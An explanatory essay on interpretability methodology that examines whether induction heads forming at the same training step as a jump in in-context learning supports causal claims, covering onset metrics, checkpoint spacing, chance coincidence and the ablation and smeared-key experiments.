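# Circuit formation and loss changes at the same training step as evidence for mechanistic claims

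## What is claimed when a circuit and a capability appear together?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behavior by the computations inside it. In some of its best-known explanations, researchers infer that a piece of internal machinery produces an ability partly because the two appear at the same point in training. The standard example comes from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which followed language models through training. Early on, within one short stretch, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. In the same stretch, they formed induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it, and their overall error fell faster than just before or after. The researchers proposed that induction heads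 might produce most of this ability to learn from context, and the shared timing was the first of their six lines of evidence.

### The basic terms

A language model learns by predicting text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. At each training step, the training program compares the model's predictions with the tokens that came next and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make those tokens slightly more probable. The loss measures how wrong the predictions are. If the model gave the correct token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, measured in nats. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, 0.9 gives 0.11, and 1 gives 0. The training loss is the average over the text that the model is training on. Researchers also save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, which they can run and analyse just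 as they would a finished model.

Most models in this literature are transformers, which consist of stacked layers. A typical layer contains several attention heads and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At each token, it gives weights to other tokens, usually earlier ones, and brings over information from those with the highest weights. An MLP block transforms the information at a single position. Every component adds its output to a running total that later layers read. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this additive design lets researchers separate the model's computation into the contributions of single components. A circuit is a set of connected components that carries out an identifiable computation.

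The induction head is part of a circuit of two heads. Suppose a story mentions "Orla Venn" and, a page later, "Orla" again. A head in an early layer stores at each position which token came just before it, so the position of "Venn" stores "preceded by Orla". When "Orla" appears again, the induction head in a later layer attends to that position and raises the probability of "Venn" as the next token. This works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. The circuit needs two layers because the later head uses the earlier head's output.

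A capability is something the model can do as measured by a stated behavioural test. For induction heads, the capability is in-context learning, which Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) describe in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* as picking up and applying new associations from the input alone, with no change to the weights. Researchers test for it in two quite different ways. Few-shot accuracy is the share of correct answers on a task that the model sees only through examples in the prompt. The token-loss difference is the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th, so a larger value means the model benefits more from extra context. Olsson and colleagues used the token-loss difference for their main argument.

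Ablation means removing or replacing a component's output in a trained model to see what performance the model loses. Grokking is a sharp rise in test performance long after the network has fitted its training data. The standard example is a small network learning modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face).

### The argument and its missing premise

Timing evidence is evidence that a circuit and a capability have the same onset, or onsets in a fixed order, where the onset is the training step at which a measure crosses a stated threshold or changes fastest. Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument from a shared onset goes roughly like this:

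1. During one short stretch of training, a circuit forms.
2. During the same stretch, the model's score on some capability rises sharply, and the loss falls with it.
3. The two changes coincide in so many models that chance is not a believable explanation.
4. Therefore the forming of the circuit produced the rise in the capability and the fall in the loss.

Premises 1 to 3 support only a weaker claim than conclusion 4, namely that the circuit and the capability are connected somehow. Reaching 4 requires the further premise that nothing else happening in that stretch of training would have produced the same change without the circuit. The argument depends most on this exclusion premise, which usually has the least evidence behind it.

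Olsson and colleagues argued in nearly these steps, and they appealed to simplicity to get from the two changes coinciding to one causing the other. They held that the changes are almost surely connected, and that the simplest explanation is that induction heads drive the improvement. They also proposed an alternative, that this might be the period when the model first learns to combine components across layers, which would produce both induction heads and other useful mechanisms. A factor that produces both the circuit and the capability is a common cause.

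Observing more training runs does little to support the exclusion premise. Another fifty runs would make chance less plausible, which supports premise 3, but a common cause would produce the same pattern in all fifty as reliably as a real effect of the circuit. Measuring at finer time intervals can help if it shows that one change precedes the other, as in the grokking studies, where the circuit grows before test accuracy changes. An experiment that changes the circuit without changing the suspected common cause can also help.

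### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

The conclusion in step 4 is the formation claim, that the circuit's formation caused the change in loss. Readers of such studies often come away believing one of two other claims. The mechanism claim is that the circuit carries out the capability in the finished model. The prerequisite claim is that the circuit had to form before the model could learn the capability. Any one of the three can be true while the other two are false.

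Suppose a language model learns to close brackets correctly. Its loss on closing brackets drops sharply around step 10,000, and a circuit that counts open brackets appears at the same checkpoint. At least three different sequences of events could have produced these observations.

In one case, only the formation claim is true. The counting circuit starts to work at step 10,000, and its output lowers the loss. Over the next 50,000 steps, an MLP block learns the same job from surface patterns in the text, and the circuit's output falls to zero. Ablating the circuit in the finished model does not reduce performance, so the circuit is not the mechanism. It was not a prerequisite either, because the MLP block still learns the job in another run where the researchers block the counting circuit from the start.

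The roles could also be reversed. The MLP block learns the surface patterns at step 10,000 and lowers the loss, while the counting circuit forms at the same time but has no effect yet because no later layer uses its output. Much later, the model comes to rely on the circuit instead, perhaps because the circuit does the same job with smaller weights, and the MLP block stops contributing. Ablating the finished model will show that it relies entirely on the circuit to close brackets, so the mechanism claim is true. But the circuit did not contribute to the drop in loss at step 10,000, when the model learned to close brackets without it.

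The prerequisite claim can also be true on its own. Suppose the counting circuit forms shortly before step 10,000 and does not change the loss itself, but supplies a signal that a later layer needs to start learning. No run without the circuit ever learns to close brackets. The later layer's learning lowers the loss a few hundred steps later, too soon for the saved checkpoints to separate the two events. The circuit fades once the later layer can compute the signal itself. One could loosely say that the circuit caused the drop, since the loss would not have dropped without it. But the formation claim is the narrower claim that the new circuit's own output lowered the loss. That is false here, since if the researchers froze the later layer, the circuit would still form but the loss would not drop.

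The closest research example of the prerequisite claim concerns grammar. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) followed the training of BERT, a model that learns by filling in masked words. Attention heads that focus on a word's syntactic neighbours appeared abruptly, and the model's scores on grammatical tests rose afterwards. That order alone would not show that the heads were needed, so the experimenters also suppressed them during training.

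The three claims also need different evidence. Barez and colleagues point out that ablating an induction head in the final model shows only that the model needs the head at that checkpoint, and leaves open whether the circuit's formation caused the capability to develop. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a science of AI must study training, and they count induction heads as a success story. They hold that an association confirmed throughout training and across settings lets researchers be "confident in the link". That seems fair if they mean only that a link exists, but the word "link" is too vague to specify which of the three claims is being made.

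### How much, and at what point in training

Each claim also comes in a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that the circuit contributes some of a capability, which can be shown by demonstrating that the capability gets worse when the circuit is removed. Showing that the circuit contributes most of the capability requires accounting for everything else that might contribute. For small models with MLP blocks, Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence as strong for "some" and medium for "majority".

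Ablating a component can give good evidence that it contributes to a capability, but very little evidence about whether it contributes most of it. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) ablated the single strongest induction head in each of eight small open models and measured the damage on an artificial copying test, with randomly chosen heads for comparison. It then ablated the MLP block in the same layer. In Pythia-70m, removing the head lowered the score by 1.41, and removing the MLP block lowered it by 2.16. The paper therefore claims that induction circuits are "causally implicated" in in-context learning, but declines to claim that attention matters more than the MLP. These figures are not shares of a whole, because the two components may depend on each other and the damage from removing each can overlap.

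Over 75% of the final token-loss difference arose while induction heads were forming. This percentage measures how much of the capability appeared in that window. Olsson and colleagues mention reading it as the share for which induction heads are responsible, and call that reading naive. The percentage would equal that share only if induction heads were the only thing that formed in the window, which is the exclusion premise again.

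Claims about the moment of formation also need to be separated from claims about the end of training. After the window, the token-loss difference used as the in-context learning score stayed roughly constant in these models, while the loss at the 50th token kept falling. Keeping the same gap below a falling baseline is probably harder, and other mechanisms may have begun to contribute. Olsson and colleagues therefore considered the case for induction heads stronger at the transition than at the end of training. Later findings cited by Barez and colleagues give this caution some support. They indicate that some induction heads turn into function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate, and that these heads come to dominate few-shot in-context learning.

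### Why researchers study training history

Researchers argue from timing despite these gaps because it is hard to work out what a finished model does by inspecting it directly, unless the model is very small. The group that studied induction heads had earlier given a near-complete account of transformers with one or two layers and no MLP blocks, but extra layers and MLP blocks make that kind of analysis much harder. According to Barez and colleagues, the relevant computation in a large model may be spread over many components, most current methods for finding circuits explain the choice of one output token at a time, and the circuits found typically account for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour. Some researchers have moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Nanda's team at Google DeepMind turned instead to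 work that it can check against concrete tasks on today's models. His argument was largely about usefulness for safety, so the move does not prove that the older goal is out of reach.

Olsson and colleagues presented timing as part of an indirect case about models too large to decode. They compared their position to that of neuroscientists, who learn how a part of the brain works by following its development, studying patients with injuries to it, disturbing it in animals, and examining a small number of neurons closely. Timing evidence corresponds to studying development, and ablation to studying injury. Unlike neuroscientists, interpretability researchers can also retrain a network from scratch with one thing changed. The group expected such indirect evidence to become common in the field and wanted to establish a norm of reporting it even when it is not conclusive.

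A second reason is that a finished model does not show how training built it, which would be true even if large models were easy to decode. Naomi Saphra argued this in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient. The title criticizes interpretability work that looks only at the end state, which she likens to explaining an animal's traits without evolution. A structure in a trained network might be vestigial, like the human tailbone. It might be a side effect of training that never did anything. Or it might have depended on an earlier structure that has since gone, as a complex eye depends on earlier light sensing.

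Vestigial structure has misled researchers at least once. Selective neurons, which respond to one class of output and little else, seemed a promising way to interpret a network. Biderman and colleagues report that one study found these neurons damaged the model's performance, and another found they were left over from an early phase of training. Someone with only the final checkpoint would have had good reason to think the neurons were important.

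Saphra has since put the point more strongly, telling Quanta Magazine (2025) that without a model's origins "you don't understand why anything works". Her earlier essay is probably closer to right. It grants that static analysis can support simple claims, such as that certain neurons activate when the input has a certain property. Static analysis could in principle support the mechanism claim too, since that claim concerns the finished model. The formation and prerequisite claims are about the past, so analyzing the final weights alone cannot settle them.

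Public model families such as Pythia and MultiBERTs include checkpoints from throughout training, so a researcher with a test for some structure can rerun it on earlier checkpoints with little extra effort. Saphra recommended doing this routinely, but warned that causal claims require interventions. As an example, she cited biologists studying antibiotic resistance, who deliberately expose bacteria to antibiotics instead of waiting for a natural experiment. She thought that even some of the claims researchers were already making from observed training runs might still need experiments to confirm them.

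## How is the moment of formation measured?

To determine when a circuit and a capability form, a researcher picks a metric for each, computes both at every checkpoint, and assigns each curve an onset. Every part of this procedure involves choices, and reasonable choices can move an onset by hundreds or thousands of training steps.

### Scoring the circuit

Most studies detect induction heads with a prefix-matching score. The researcher gives the model a string of *s* random tokens followed by the same string again, without its last token. Because the tokens are random, familiar phrases are no help. At each token of the repeat, an induction head should attend to whatever came next the first time round, and the score is the average share of attention that lands there. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, use a formula that can be written out for a single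 head as

PM = [A(*s*+1, 2) + A(*s*+2, 3) + … + A(2*s*−1, *s*)] / (*s* − 1)

where A(*j*, *k*) is the share of its attention that the head gives to position *k* while the model processes position *j*.

If *s* = 4 and the text is "lamp river seven cloud lamp river seven", an induction head at the second "lamp" (position 5) should attend to "river" (position 2). At the second "river" it should attend to "seven" (position 3), and at the second "seven" to "cloud" (position 4). If the three attention weights are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the score is their average, 0.6. A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.17 on a text this short, and far less on a long one. Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens repeated four times. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) used 50 tokens repeated twice and averaged over 1,000 such strings.

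The prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends. An induction head must also copy the token it attends to, which Olsson and colleagues measured separately. In their models with more than 16 layers, they found a few heads that matched prefixes well but had negative copying scores. A study that tracks only prefix matching would count these heads as part of the circuit.

A model can have over a thousand heads, so the researcher must also reduce many scores to one curve. The highest score in the model rises as soon as one head forms. Yin and Steinhardt instead plotted the average over the top 2% of heads, which rises later if the heads form one after another. Choosing the heads by their scores in the finished model could miss those whose scores peaked early and then declined. Many heads followed this pattern in an ordinary one-billion-parameter model that Şahin and colleagues trained,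 in which 12 of 128 heads reached scores above 0.8.

Researchers need different scores for other circuits. For networks that grok modular addition, they compute restricted loss by isolating the circuit's contribution and excluded loss by removing it.

### Scoring the capability

The token-loss difference is

TLD = L(50) − L(500)

where L(*k*) is the loss at the *k*-th token, averaged over many texts. If a model averages 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, its TLD is 0.4 nats. The sign causes some confusion. Olsson and colleagues formally defined their in-context learning score the other way round, as the 500th minus the 50th, so improvement appears as a falling curve, although parts of their text give the gain as a positive number. Yin and Steinhardt reversed the subtraction so that higher means better, and Şahin and colleagues do the same.

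To measure few-shot accuracy, Yin and Steinhardt put ten solved examples and one query in each prompt, and used 100 prompts for each of 19 tasks. A typical prompt might list ten countries with their capitals and end with another country without its capital.

These two measures can move separately. TLD covers all kinds of text, and ordinary text is full of repetition. In the training data that Şahin and colleagues used, copying what followed an earlier matching pair of tokens would correctly predict 31.7% of tokens. Learning to copy can therefore raise TLD a great deal without helping a model name a capital that the prompt never mentions. A model that learns more capitals will also improve its few-shot accuracy, even if it has become no better at using context.

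TLD is also a difference, so it doesn't change when the loss at both positions falls by the same amount. Olsson and colleagues found roughly the same TLD in a two-layer model and in one with 13 billion parameters. The larger model predicted better throughout, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, before the first position TLD uses. Ablation experiments also distinguish the two measures.

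Copying can also raise few-shot accuracy. When a task has only a few possible answers, the right one often appears among the solved examples, and a model can answer correctly by repeating it. When Şahin and colleagues rebuilt their prompts to exclude the target answer, the ordinary model's average accuracy over 34 tasks fell from 20.6% to 15.1%. An onset measured with the original prompts could therefore partly reflect when the model began copying.

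### From two curves to two onsets

Suppose one training run produces these scores (the numbers are invented):

| Training step | Prefix-matching score | Token-loss difference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 1,200 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 1,300 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| 1,400 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 1,500 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| 1,600 | 0.85 | 0.40 |

Different rules for assigning an onset give different answers:

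| Rule | Circuit onset | Capability onset |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches 25% of final value | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Reaches 50% of final value | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| Reaches 90% of final value | 1,400 | 1,500 |
| Changes fastest | 1,200–1,300 | 1,300–1,400 |
| Accelerates most | 1,100 | 1,300 |

The same run can support a claim that the capability came first, that the two coincided, or that the circuit came first. The 25% rule gives a misleading onset because TLD was already at a quarter of its final value when the record began. If the threshold is a quarter of the *rise*, the onsets become 1,200 and 1,300. Baselines are rarely zero in real models either. Şahin and colleagues found a prefix-matching score of 0.076 in the best head of an untrained model.

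The acceleration rule comes from earlier work on how models acquire skills. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, use it to mark the start of a sudden change. For a rising score *f*, it picks the step *t* that maximises

[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)]

which is the gain over the next Δ steps minus the gain over the previous Δ. The rule needs no threshold, but it does need a value for Δ. A small Δ picks up noise, and a large one blurs the date.

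Olsson and colleagues used the rate of change of the in-context learning score to define a window, then observed that induction heads formed inside it. They did not assign separate onsets to the circuit and the capability. Their method is a fair way to show overlap, but it gives little information about which change came first.

### How far apart the checkpoints are

No rule can date an event more precisely than the gap between checkpoints. For their small models, Olsson and colleagues saved 200 checkpoints, one every 50 steps, or about every 50 million tokens. For their large models they had only 15 (14 for the largest), most of them at doublings of the step number. They place the change at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, a window that spans one doubling. For the smaller models in the large series, the nearby checkpoints fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one lies inside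 the window. They warned that co-occurrence is weaker evidence with only 15 points in time.

Yin and Steinhardt had eight checkpoints from training runs of 143,000 steps. They date induction heads to about step 1,000 and function-vector heads to about step 16,000, a gap wide enough to detect with so few checkpoints. They also observe that few-shot accuracy starts rising at around the same time as induction heads appear, but it is much less certain that the two coincide, because eight checkpoints could easily miss a delay of several hundred steps.

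Logarithmic spacing can also change when a score appears to rise fastest. Suppose a score is 0.1 at step 1,000, 0.3 at 2,000, 0.6 at 4,000 and 0.8 at 8,000. It rises fastest between steps 1,000 and 2,000 if the rise is measured per step, and between 2,000 and 4,000 if it is measured per doubling. Both measures are valid, but a researcher who dates the circuit with one and the capability with the other will introduce an artificial delay between them.

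### Jumps that come from the metric

An all-or-nothing measure can make gradual learning look sudden. The best-known version of this objection concerns model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described abilities that stay near chance until models reach some critical scale, then rise well above it. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the researcher's choice of metric produces the apparent jumps. They argued that nonlinear or discontinuous metrics give sharp rises, while linear or continuous metrics give smooth curves on the same model outputs.

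*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, states the mechanism formally. Let Z be a continuous score and τ the threshold for success. The benchmark reports only the probability that Z exceeds τ, which can rise sharply while the distribution of Z shifts smoothly.

The same thing happens over training steps. Suppose an answer has five tokens, and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of an exact match is *p*⁵, so as *p* climbs steadily from 0.5 to 0.9, exact-match accuracy rises from 3% to 59%. Per-token accuracy is 50% at the start of this climb, but exact-match accuracy does not reach 50% until *p* is about 0.87. If *p* gains 0.05 every 1,000 steps, the two measures reach 50% about 7,400 steps apart, although both reflect the same steady improvement. A study that pairs a continuous circuit score with an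 exact-match test could therefore find that the circuit formed first only because exact-match accuracy rises later.

Several replies in the original dispute found jumps that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and C-Eval. It measured accuracy, the probability of the correct choice, and the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth. All three began to improve once the training loss fell below a certain level.

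*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer. Models trained on addition still fell into two separate groups, one good and one bad. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous abrupt changes during training in several continuous statistics, such as word length and vocabulary. Those statistics all describe the same generated text, so their agreement is probably weaker evidence than it seems.

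Some later evidence favours the sceptics. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a re-evaluation of two leaderboard snapshots, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, in which none of twelve benchmarks showed the classic sharp transition. But that comparison is between models, and models that jump at different sizes could average out to a gentle slope, so it cannot rule out a jump within one training run. The choice of metric can make gradual change look like a jump, but it does not explain every jump.

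Both TLD and the prefix-matching score are continuous, so Schaeffer's objection in its simplest form does not apply to the induction-head result. But a continuous score can still be strongly nonlinear. Attention weights come from a softmax, which exponentiates a raw match score for each token and divides by the total. Suppose a head attends to 100 tokens, and all but the right one have a raw score of zero. As the right token's raw score goes from 2 to 4, 6 and 8, its attention weight goes from 0.07 to 0.36, 0.80 and 0.97. Steady growth in the network's weights could therefore look like a head forming abruptly.

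### What an average loss hides

The loss curve, by contrast, can make sudden learning look gradual, because it averages over a huge number of tokens and most skills affect few of them. If a new skill cuts the loss by 1 nat on 1% of tokens, the average falls by 0.01 nats. A hundred such skills, each learned abruptly but at different times, would add up to a smooth decline. To support their own result, Olsson and colleagues made the related argument that a change visible on the overall curve must be widespread, since learning something like arithmetic would barely affect the curve.

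Kangaslahti and colleagues looked for these hidden changes with a method called POLCA, which splits up the loss in two ways. It follows each token separately, and it divides each token's change in loss among different directions in which the weights moved. To find useful directions, it takes those along which the loss curves most sharply at successive checkpoints. The change credited to direction *b* for a token is then roughly

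(slope of that token's loss along *b*) × (distance the weights moved along *b*)

plus a correction for curvature. Finally, an algorithm groups tokens whose credited losses changed in similar ways at similar times.

The first test of POLCA used a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions, but not the skill of carrying a 1. Only 51% of tokens in the purest group involved a carry, compared with 97% when the tokens were grouped with POLCA. After step 1,000, where the average loss flattens, 35.5% of POLCA's groups had a breakthrough, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss did. A 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia gave similar results for grammatical constructions. Some of that model's groups changed in opposite directions, so their changes partly cancelled in the average.

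These results are good evidence that a model can keep changing while its loss curve is flat, but weaker evidence that learning consists mostly of breakthroughs. The analysis kept only directions along which the average loss fell and, within each direction, only tokens whose own credited loss fell. In the arithmetic model, this discarded almost half of the tokens on average. The purity figures also describe the best group rather than a typical one. The method needs very frequent checkpoints (every 20 steps in the arithmetic model), which may be impractical for large models.

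### How often chance would produce a match

Fifteen checkpoints leave 14 intervals. If two unrelated jumps are each equally likely to fall in any interval, the probability that both fall in the same one is 1 in 14, or about 7%. But the intervals are seldom equally likely. If both jumps must happen in the first four, perhaps because models learn simple patterns early, and those four are equally likely, the probability is 1 in 4. In general, the probability of a match is the sum, over all intervals, of the probability that both jumps fall in that interval. Also counting jumps in neighbouring intervals as a match raises the probabilities in the two examples to about 20% and 63%.

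Hidden breakthroughs make coincidental matches even more likely. Suppose a researcher could have noticed any of ten unrelated jumps, each equally likely to fall in any of the 14 intervals. The chance that at least one falls in the same interval as the circuit's formation is 52%.

If the match appears in ten models and each model is an independent draw, the probability that all ten match by chance is 1/4 multiplied by itself ten times, or about one in a million. With 1/14, it is about one in 290 billion. But models that share their data, architecture and schedule may all make the same jumps at the same steps. If both jumps fall in the third interval in one such model, they will fall there in all ten, and the probability of ten matches is the same 1 in 4 as for one.

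Real cases probably lie in between. Suppose each model after the first has a 90% chance of repeating the first model's outcome because of the shared setup, and otherwise draws afresh. The probability of ten matches is then

1/4 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 1/4)⁹ ≈ 0.12

or about one in eight. Even if the chance of repeating is only 50%, the result is about one in 275, still thousands of times more likely than the naive figure.

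Olsson and colleagues trained all the models that shared a dataset on the same examples in the same order. They varied architecture and size, and they retrained the small models on a second dataset made up only of books, where the change appeared in the same way. That retraining is stronger evidence against coincidence than another model trained on the original data would be, because if circuit formation and the loss change were unrelated, the new data could have made them occur at different steps.

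## What did the induction-head study find?

Olsson and colleagues suspected that circuits like the small two-head one produce most of the in-context learning in large transformers. They could not take these large models apart directly, so they made six arguments and graded each one separately for small attention-only models (those with no MLP blocks), small models with MLP blocks, and large models. The grades get lower as the models get bigger, which some later accounts of the study leave out.

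### How two heads complete a pattern

An attention head computes a query, a key and a value at each position, each of which is a list of numbers. How much the head attends from the current position to an earlier one depends on how well the current position's query matches the earlier position's key. The information it brings back depends on the earlier position's value.

In the sequence A B … A, an induction head must attend from the second A to B. A one-layer model can't do this because the key at B contains no information about the token before B. A query from the second A can match the first A, or tokens that often occur with A in the training data, but it can't select a token based on whether it followed A.

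Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found that a one-layer attention-only model combines a table of which token tends to follow which with a large set of rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely". Many of these rules are crude copying, and 10 of the 12 heads in the model they examined were mostly copying heads. But such a head relies on statistics from training about which tokens can plausibly follow which, so it helps little with a new pair of tokens.

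A second layer removes this limit. The first head of the circuit, a previous-token head, records at B that A came just before it. The induction head computes its key at B from the running total, which now includes that record, so the key matches the query from the second A.

Elhage and colleagues tested this account on random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a stricter test in a comment printed with the 2022 study. His group replaced a head's real attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the performance lost by deleting the head this recovered. It recovered 99% for the previous-token head and about 65% for the induction head, with a further 10% when the idealised induction head could also match on two tokens in a row. The account therefore describes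 the previous-token head almost completely but leaves some of the induction head's behaviour unexplained.

Literal repetition is only part of in-context learning, so the hypothesis about large models requires a looser version of the circuit. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads in large models match by similarity. They predict B after A because a similar pair, A\* followed by B\*, appeared earlier. For example, A\* and B\* might be the same two words in another language.

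### Four changes in one window

The study covers 34 transformers, each trained once. The small models had one to six layers and were trained on about 10 billion tokens. The full-scale models, which the team's employer, Anthropic, also used for other projects, ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. The rest were models with the same designs as the small ones but trained on books instead, and a few models with an altered architecture.

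In every model with more than one layer, four things changed during the same short stretch of training, which the team put at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. For the large models, this was perhaps 1–2% of the way through.

The token-loss difference rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there. Induction heads formed, as judged by their prefix-matching scores. The loss curve had a small bump, where the loss fell more steeply than just before or after. Throughout the rest of training, the curve only flattened.

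The fourth change was in the pattern of the models' predictions. The team took one token from each of 10,000 texts and recorded the model's loss on all of them at every checkpoint. They treated each checkpoint's 10,000 losses as a single point and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to plot each model's training as a path on a plane. The paths turned sharply inside the window.

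None of this happened in the one-layer models. That fits the theory, but the team called it pretty weak evidence by itself because one-layer models could differ from deeper ones in many ways.

Three of the four changes come from the same token losses, so it is not very surprising that they agree. The match in timing between those losses and the attention heads does need explaining, because the team measured the heads separately, on random text.

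They also checked that the jump did not depend on choosing the 50th and 500th tokens. Before the window, the loss largely stopped improving around the 50th token of a text, but after the window it kept falling well past that point.

The most persuasive detail is probably a prediction that got worse during the window. The team compared the predictions of models from the start and end of the window on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. Most of the differences involved repeated tokens. The later model was much better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. But it was worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A head that copies what followed the last "Mrs" would cause this mistake, while a general improvement in language skill would not obviously do so. The team presented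 this comparison as an anecdote, and it cannot show how much of the overall gain comes from copying.

### Was anything scheduled to change at that point?

A scheduled change in the training settings could suddenly shift several measures at once. Olsson and colleagues reported that the window did not appear to match any scheduled change in the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), its warm-up (the early period in which it rises), or weight decay (a pull on the weights towards zero).

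The study's technical details complicate this check. The researchers give a different window for the small models, about 1 to 3 billion tokens, and the warm-up ended inside it, at 1.5 billion. They reduced weight decay at about 5 billion tokens, well after the small models' window but right at the edge of the one they quote in their main argument. In the two largest models, the number of tokens per training step started to rise after 2.15 billion tokens, just before the main window.

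None of these seems to explain the whole pattern well. The small one-layer models had the same warm-up as the deeper ones but showed no transition, and the four smaller full-scale models went through the transition with no rise in tokens per step. The warm-up could still have affected *when* the small models changed, and the study has no run with a different warm-up to test this.

The team graded the timing argument as medium and correlational for all three groups of models, both for the claim that induction heads contribute some in-context learning and for the claim that they contribute most of it. The argument gives limited support to the claim about the heads' formation. It provides little evidence about whether the heads still produce in-context learning in the finished model, and it cannot show that they had to form before in-context learning could improve.

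### The smeared-key experiment

For their second argument the team changed the architecture, so that the key at B could include information about the token before it without help from an earlier layer. In a smeared-key model, each head uses a blend of the key at the current position and the key at the previous one:

k′(*j*) = *s* × k(*j*) + (1 − *s*) × k(*j* − 1)

Here k(*j*) is the ordinary key at position *j*, and *s* is a number between 0 and 1. The model learns a separate *s* = 1/(1 + e^(−α)) for each head, where α is an unrestricted parameter. The head is an ordinary one if *s* is 1, and every key comes entirely from the token before if *s* is 0. The first token in a text keeps its own key.

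Suppose a text contains "Orla Venn" and later "Orla" again. In this invented example, the query at the second "Orla" has a raw match of 8 with the ordinary key for "Orla" and 0 with every other key. An ordinary head in the first layer would attend to "Orla" itself. With *s* = 0.25, the match with the first "Orla" drops to 0.25 × 8 = 2, while the match with "Venn" rises to 0.75 × 8 = 6. After the softmax, "Venn" gets e⁴, or about 55, times as much attention as the first "Orla". The blending does not affect the values, so the head still copies "Venn" from that position, and one head in one layer can do what otherwise takes the two-head circuit.

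If induction heads are the main mechanism, a one-layer smeared-key model should go through the transition, which ordinary one-layer models never do. Deeper models might go through it earlier, since only one head has to form. If induction heads are one of several major causes, part of the gain should come early and the rest at the usual time.

The results matched the first set of predictions. The one-layer smeared-key model developed in-context learning, and the two-layer one developed it earlier than an ordinary two-layer model trained the same way. The team wrote that this held for "two-layer and larger models", but they presented smeared-key models with only one and two layers. They graded the argument as medium for both groups of small models and weak for large ones.

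Barez and colleagues treat this experiment as the study's test of whether the circuit's formation caused the capability to develop. It is better evidence for the formation claim than more observed runs would be. It also helps address a possible common cause that the study's team proposed, which is that models learn at this point to combine components across layers. A one-layer model has no second attention layer to combine with the first, so that cannot be why the one-layer smeared-key model improved.

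Still, smearing the keys gives every head access to the previous token, which a head could use for things other than induction, such as recognising a two-word phrase and recalling what usually goes with it. Some of the gain might come from these other uses. Olsson and colleagues concluded only that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large increase in in-context learning, and noted that larger models could well use other mechanisms too.

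The experiment is weaker evidence for the prerequisite claim. Ordinary one-layer models have neither induction heads nor much in-context learning, but they also lack everything else that a second layer makes possible. A direct test would stop a model with enough layers from forming the circuit, as later researchers did by suppressing copying during training.

### Removing heads throughout training

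The team considered ablation by far their strongest evidence. They ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads in the small models, at checkpoints throughout training as well as at the end.

The researchers ran each model twice. In the first run, they recorded where every head attended. In the second, they set one head's output to zero and kept every other head's attention pattern the same as in the first run. This measures the head's contribution to the content of later predictions but excludes its effect on where later heads attend. These ablations therefore understate the role of previous-token heads, which contribute to the circuit by affecting where the induction head attends.

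The team scored each ablation in two ways. One was the change in the token-loss difference. The other asked whether removing the head was like undoing the transition. They listed how the loss on each of the 10,000 test tokens had changed across the window, scaled that list to length 1, and multiplied it entry by entry with the changes caused by removing the head, then added up the products. Suppose there were only three tokens, and the window changed their losses by −0.8, −0.6 and 0, while removing a head changes them by +0.4, +0.3 and +0.2. The first list already has length 1, so the result is

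(−0.8 × 0.4) + (−0.6 × 0.3) + (0 × 0.2) = −0.5

Induction heads in the small models scored negative on this measure, which means that removing one mostly worsened predictions of the same tokens the model had learned to predict better during the window.

In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads, from the start of the transition to the end of training. This supports the mechanism claim for those models. The ablations also support the formation claim because they covered the transition, when the heads' output was already producing the gain in in-context learning as it appeared. These results don't show whether the models could have learned in-context learning another way.

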